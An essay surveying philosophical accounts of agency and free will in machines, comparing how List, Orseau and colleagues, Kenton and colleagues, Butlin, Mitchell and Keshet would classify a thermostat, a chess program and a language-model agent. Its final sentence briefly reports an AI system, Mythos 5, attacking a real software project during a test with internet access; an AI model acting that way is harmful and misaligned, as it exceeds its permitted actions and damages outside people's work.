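Nobody could test a network for the power that agent-causal theorists describe. Other accounts of agency are easier to apply because they depend on what a system does, how it works or how it came about. Which machines count as agents depends on the account. Three useful test cases are a thermostat, a conventional chess program that searches through moves and scores the results, and a language-model agent. A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and turns the model's replies into actions such as running code or sending emails.

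### When a simpler explanation will do

List credits a system with free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, one that pursues goals based on its beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action, and for List, whether it does depends on the level at which we describe the system. And its beliefs, desires and intentions must control what it does. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states, so a machine could have both without feeling anything.

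The condition of control requires that an intention make a difference to the action. Suppose List raises his arm to vote "yes". His intention controls the movement if he would not have raised his arm without that intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his neurons usually fails this test, because he could have had the same intention and raised his arm with his neurons in a slightly different state.

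List would credit a system with free will only if viewing it as a choice-maker explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. A thermostat fails this test because its bending metal strip explains everything it does, even though we could say it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. List also excludes chess programs, on the grounds that a rule assigning one move to each position explains their play. This argument is weaker, as he partly concedes in a note. There are far too many chess positions to write the rule out, and the short way to state it, "play the move with the highest score", still refers to options and their evaluation, so it doesn't replace the explanation in terms of choice.

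*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies the same three conditions to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain either machine is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that both have "functional free will". He does not claim that they are conscious or that they have physical free will, which would require their intentions to alter chains of physical causes. List avoids this distinction because it might make functional free will sound like a lesser kind, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents and has no physical kind.

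"Only workable way" is a strong claim, since some choices by language models have simpler explanations. If an agent always uses the first tool it is offered, and switches when someone reorders the tools, position explains its choice better than any goal. The same agent might work towards a goal over hundreds of steps, in a way that position could not explain. List's test may therefore give different results for different parts of one system's behaviour.

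### Comparing the explanations by probability

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison of explanations into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A/(A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the device explanations.

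The paper tests this with a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. In each agent explanation, the triangle is heading for a particular balloon but occasionally makes mistakes. In the device explanations, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead. If the triangle takes five steps in a straight line across empty squares, the paper's formulas give a D of 1/56. If the line leads directly towards a distant red balloon and away from the other three, A is about 1/24, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 70%. If the balloons are placed so that the same five steps lead away from all four, A is only about 1/1,460 and the probability drops to 4%.

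On this account the thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of weights, but describing it as an agent takes only a short sentence, "it wants to win at Go". A strong chess network would count as an agent for the same reason, although List would probably look for a simpler explanation.

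*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems with this method. If a system makes only a single yes-or-no decision, its rule is already so simple that a description of its goal could not be shorter. The method also considers only what a system actually does, and a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it were trying to stop the water.

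### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The rock is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the wrong direction. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left, which makes it an agent because it adapts.

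A thermostat fails this test. If we rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar argument about networks trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the weights no longer change, so in general the trained network is not an agent by itself. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different network in a different environment.

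Language-model agents may be an exception. If we swapped the effects of an agent's "save" and "delete" commands, it could detect that the first file had disappeared, record this in its notes and use the other command from then on, even though its weights are fixed. By this definition it would be an agent for as long as its notes last. The chess program is harder to classify. It won't detect that its opponent has started playing by different rules, but it will choose different moves if someone updates the rules it uses in its search. We could count that update as either informing the program or rebuilding it.

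*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines agency as the ability to model the consequences of one's different possible actions, which is close to Drescher's idea of a choice machine. The chess program meets this condition because it works out where each of its moves could lead, though it may fail the other test, which also concerns the effects of actions.

Other writers treat agency as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues' method because it only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, and proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also describes a spectrum, but leaves thermostats off it because they cannot adapt. It distinguishes language models, which work from correlations between prompts and responses, from self-driving vehicles, which use models of how their actions change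 the world.

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have to different extents: representing its surroundings and options, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these, while a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has several. Current AI agents form plans and set themselves smaller goals, but their final goals mostly come from people.

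### Agency that depends on training

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for agency in a system's history. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour a system has learned to produce because one of its internal states indicates something about the world. For example, a bird can learn to peck whenever its visual system detects a red pellet. Butlin objects that an image classifier would also qualify, because it learns to answer "panda" when its activations indicate a panda, even though it isn't pursuing anything.

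He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to do things because of what they make possible later. A method called Q-learning shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward it can expect after taking an action a in a situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

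where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount for later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose a player gives up a piece in a game, which earns no immediate reward and has an estimated value of 0.2. If the best next move has a value of 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52. The system raises its estimate for giving up the piece, because of where that move led. An image classifier can't learn in this way, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

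Butlin's account does not count a thermostat as an agent, because its designers built in its responses. It also excludes a chess program that plans with rules its programmers supplied but never learns. On this account, a network that learned chess by reinforcement learning is an agent, even after its weights stop changing, because its moves still result from that learning. Kenton and colleagues generally do not count such a network as an agent once its weights are fixed.

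On Butlin's account, a second network trained to copy the first one's moves would not be an agent, even if it copied them perfectly. In principle, the two networks could have identical weights. No experiment on them could then show which was the agent, and anyone predicting their moves could ignore the difference. The blog post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* objects to calling every system trained by reinforcement learning an agent, because this assumes an answer to a question researchers still need to investigate.

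Butlin wrote in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their predictions during training do not affect what they read next. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks such as fixing software, where an early command changes what the model sees later. This training comes much closer to meeting his requirement. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université in Paris, Butlin later considered basic chatbots borderline but accepted that systems with a memory, a list of goals and a way of reflecting on past events are agents. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argued that reinforcement learners which use a model to search ahead can act for reasons.

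### Reasons for doubt

Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should not see AI systems as acting on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. He describes the result as a collaboration between humans and machines. List replies that a system may be an agent only while it is working on a task, much as an animal's agency is dormant while it hibernates. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to unanticipated threats. Nyholm's description fits a chatbot that answers one question better than it fits this drone. But people still assign the drone its mission, as they may for a soldier who follows orders, so the disagreement is partly about whether an agent has to choose its own final goals.

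Luciano Floridi separates agency from intelligence. In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders argued that a system can be an agent without having free will or mental states, if we describe it at a suitable level. More recently he has called language models "intelligence-free" agents. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier does not accept that these systems lack intelligence, and she questions whether they are agents. She would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require that an agent's history, ability to adapt and surroundings influence its goals as well as its actions.

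Other sceptics tie agency to life. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues in *Free Agents* (2023) that agency evolved because living things have to act in order to persist. A bacterium that swims towards food is doing something for itself, since it will die if it fails. AI-Humanity's *Desire homuncularism* takes a similar view from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who traces purpose to systems that maintain themselves through the active work of their parts, unlike a rock, which lasts only because it resists change. On these views, none of the three machines is an agent, because nothing they do keeps them in existence.

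These views explain why a goal can matter to an organism, which the formal definitions leave out. But it is less obvious that only self-maintenance can give a system goals. Someone could build a language-model agent that has to earn money to rent its servers and shuts down if it fails. Its survival would then depend on its actions, although it still wouldn't build or repair its own parts as a bacterium does. If the system still lacked agency, the reason would have to be something about living bodies other than the need to act to survive.

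Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. When someone thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to that person, whereas a thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. He adds that they do not treat their outputs as commitments. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without trying to reconcile the two. Random sampling does not give models this agency, he argues, because it adds variety without making the output the model's own.

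Most people who defend machine agency would agree with Keshet about sampling, since acting at random doesn't give a system control. His other claims are weaker. He writes that developers do not use sampling during training, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own answers, and the rewards for them change its weights. Against functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, he argues that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That doesn't answer functionalists who also require the right inner workings, as Chalmers does in his account of computation. Keshet could still claim that states with all the right causal roles might mean nothing to the system, but no test of behaviour or activations could settle that.

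In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on anthropology and sociology to dispute an assumption behind nearly all of these accounts, that agency is purely a property of an individual system.

The table applies five of the accounts to the test cases. Where an account's author does not discuss a case, the entry follows from that author's definition.

| Account | Thermostat | Conventional chess program | Language-model agent |
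|---|---|---|---|
| List | No | No | Yes, if no simpler explanation is practical |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Yes, if its goal is simpler to describe than its rule | Yes, on tasks where a goal explains its actions more simply |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only together with its designers | Unclear | Yes, while it adapts to new effects |
| Butlin | No | No, unless it learns | Yes, if it learned which actions pay off later |
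| Mitchell | No | No | No |

The language-model agent does at least as well as the thermostat on every account, but the verdict on it usually depends on a condition. Researchers can check those conditions only with evidence about the particular system.

### How much a choice-like answer shows

Suppose someone asks a language model which of two dishes it would like, and it answers "chicken, because I prefer something light". This answer is evidence of agency only if an agent would be more likely to give it than a system that isn't one. Language models learn from text in which people make choices, give reasons and describe what they want. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that, to predict such text, models infer things about the people who might have written it, including what they intend to communicate. A model that predicts such text well is therefore likely to write about preferences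 whether or not it has any.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an agent would give a choice-like answer with a probability of 0.9, and a system without agency with a probability of 0.8. Someone who starts with a 50% credence that the model is an agent should move to

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

Now suppose researchers find something that would appear with probability 0.6 in an agent but only 0.1 in a system without agency. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.86 that the system is an agent.

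| Finding | Probability if an agent | Probability if not | New credence, starting from 50% | New credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choice-like answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 11% |
| A finding that imitation makes unlikely | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 40% |

The choice-like answer is weaker evidence of agency than the other finding, even though an agent is more likely to produce it. The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between its probability if the system is an agent and its probability if it is not. A sceptic who starts with a 10% credence that the system is an agent has good reason to ignore the choice-like answer, but should take the other finding seriously.

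Asking many similar questions adds little evidence of agency, because skill at predicting human text would explain all the choice-like answers. Once we know that a model has this skill, another such answer is almost equally likely whether or not the model is an agent. If ten answers were independent, each with the same likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, they would raise a credence in agency from 50% to 76%, but their shared explanation makes the actual increase smaller.

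Better evidence would be something that imitation alone is unlikely to produce. The Sokoban networks provide some, because they learned from rewards without reading human text. When such a network represents a route and drops it after finding an obstacle further along, it can't be repeating how people describe their plans. On accounts that base agency on planning or on learning from consequences, this is strong evidence of agency.

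Researchers could reverse the effects of a language model's actions and see whether it adapts. The environment would have to be unlike anything in its training text, because otherwise the model could imitate what people write about learning from their mistakes. Researchers could also test whether the model is a choice machine by altering its prediction about an option it rejects. If this changed the model's choice, even on new kinds of choice, the result would be hard to explain as a habit of producing certain words. But it would not show whose choice it was, because a model that predicts what a careful shopper would buy might compare the products in detail without wanting any of them.

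Researchers can also check whether a goal carries over to other wordings, unrelated tasks and different roles. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with a writing competition. If the models had done better work for the causes they ranked highly, that would have been good evidence that the rankings reflected general motives, because rankings that were only a way of answering survey questions would be unlikely to affect the models' work. Their work for those causes was no better, which is some evidence against general motives.

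The probabilities in these calculations depend on what "agent" means. On Mitchell's view, none of these findings should change anyone's mind, because a network in a data centre does not maintain itself, whatever its activations contain. On Butlin's view, records of how developers trained the network could be more informative than anything it does. Two people may therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a machine is an agent.

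### Which entity would be the agent?

In "the model chose", "the model" could mean the trained network, one run of it, a character it portrays, or the larger system that includes its memory and tools. These can differ in their goals. For example, a shop and its customer might use the same network to negotiate with each other, with one run trying to raise the price and the other trying to lower it. Each run would then have a goal in the negotiation, but the network as a whole would have no single goal.

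List attributes free will to the choice-making system that a computer runs, not to the computer. He compares this with a person, who makes choices although their brain, as an organ, does not. This rules out the hardware as the thing that chooses, but the network, the run, the character and the larger system all remain candidates.

Choices made in character are harder to treat as evidence of agency. A language model can write as Macbeth and choose to murder the king, but Shakespeare also wrote Macbeth's choices, and readers don't normally conclude from them that Macbeth exists. According to the Sorbonne slides, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini propose that something lacks a mind of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A puppet fails this test because the puppeteer decides each movement. Fictional characters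 also fail, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language-model agents pass, since no designer has beliefs about each of their outputs.

Oddly, whether this test excludes a character that a network portrays depends on whether the network itself has beliefs and desires about what the character should do. If it does, the network resembles an author, and the character fails. If it doesn't, there is no author behind the character's choices, so the test no longer excludes the character, though this alone would not show that the character has a mind.

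The larger system can also contain more than one agent. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common training method in which one part, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. They count these as two agents because the critic aims for accurate estimates and the actor aims for actions that the critic rates highly. In less detail, the same system looks like a single agent that seeks reward, and both descriptions are accurate. Inconsistent choices are much weaker evidence of several agents, because one system can use several rankings.

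Researchers could learn more by replacing one part of a system and seeing which goals persist. Suppose a language-model agent is searching for a flat with a garden, and its developers switch to a different network halfway through. If the new network uses the agent's notes to continue the search, the goal belonged more to the larger system than to the old network. But if a network showed the same unusual preference in every role, without any mention of it in the prompt or the notes, the preference would be better attributed to the network.

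### Consciousness and moral responsibility

None of this settles whether a machine is conscious. List's conditions concern what others can observe or infer about a system, while consciousness concerns what it is like to be that system. In his view, something could in principle make choices without experiencing anything, or have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. Some philosophers think agency requires consciousness, but they would need a separate argument for that, since the formal definitions don't refer to experience.

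Agency is not enough for moral responsibility either. List thinks that great apes probably have free will but lack most of the moral understanding that responsibility requires. Keshet sets stricter conditions, under which a responsible agent must be able to see an action as its own and answer for it. A person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure does not meet these conditions. Keshet might be right that language models cannot bear responsibility even if they are agents by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

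When a machine does harm, it is easy to confuse whether it is an agent with whether it is responsible. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks that moral responsibility may move from developers to AI agents, although he accepts that free will is not sufficient for it. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the systems. Even if Mythos 5 was an agent when it attacked a real software project, the people who ran the test with internet access may still be responsible, much as an owner may be when a dog bites someone.
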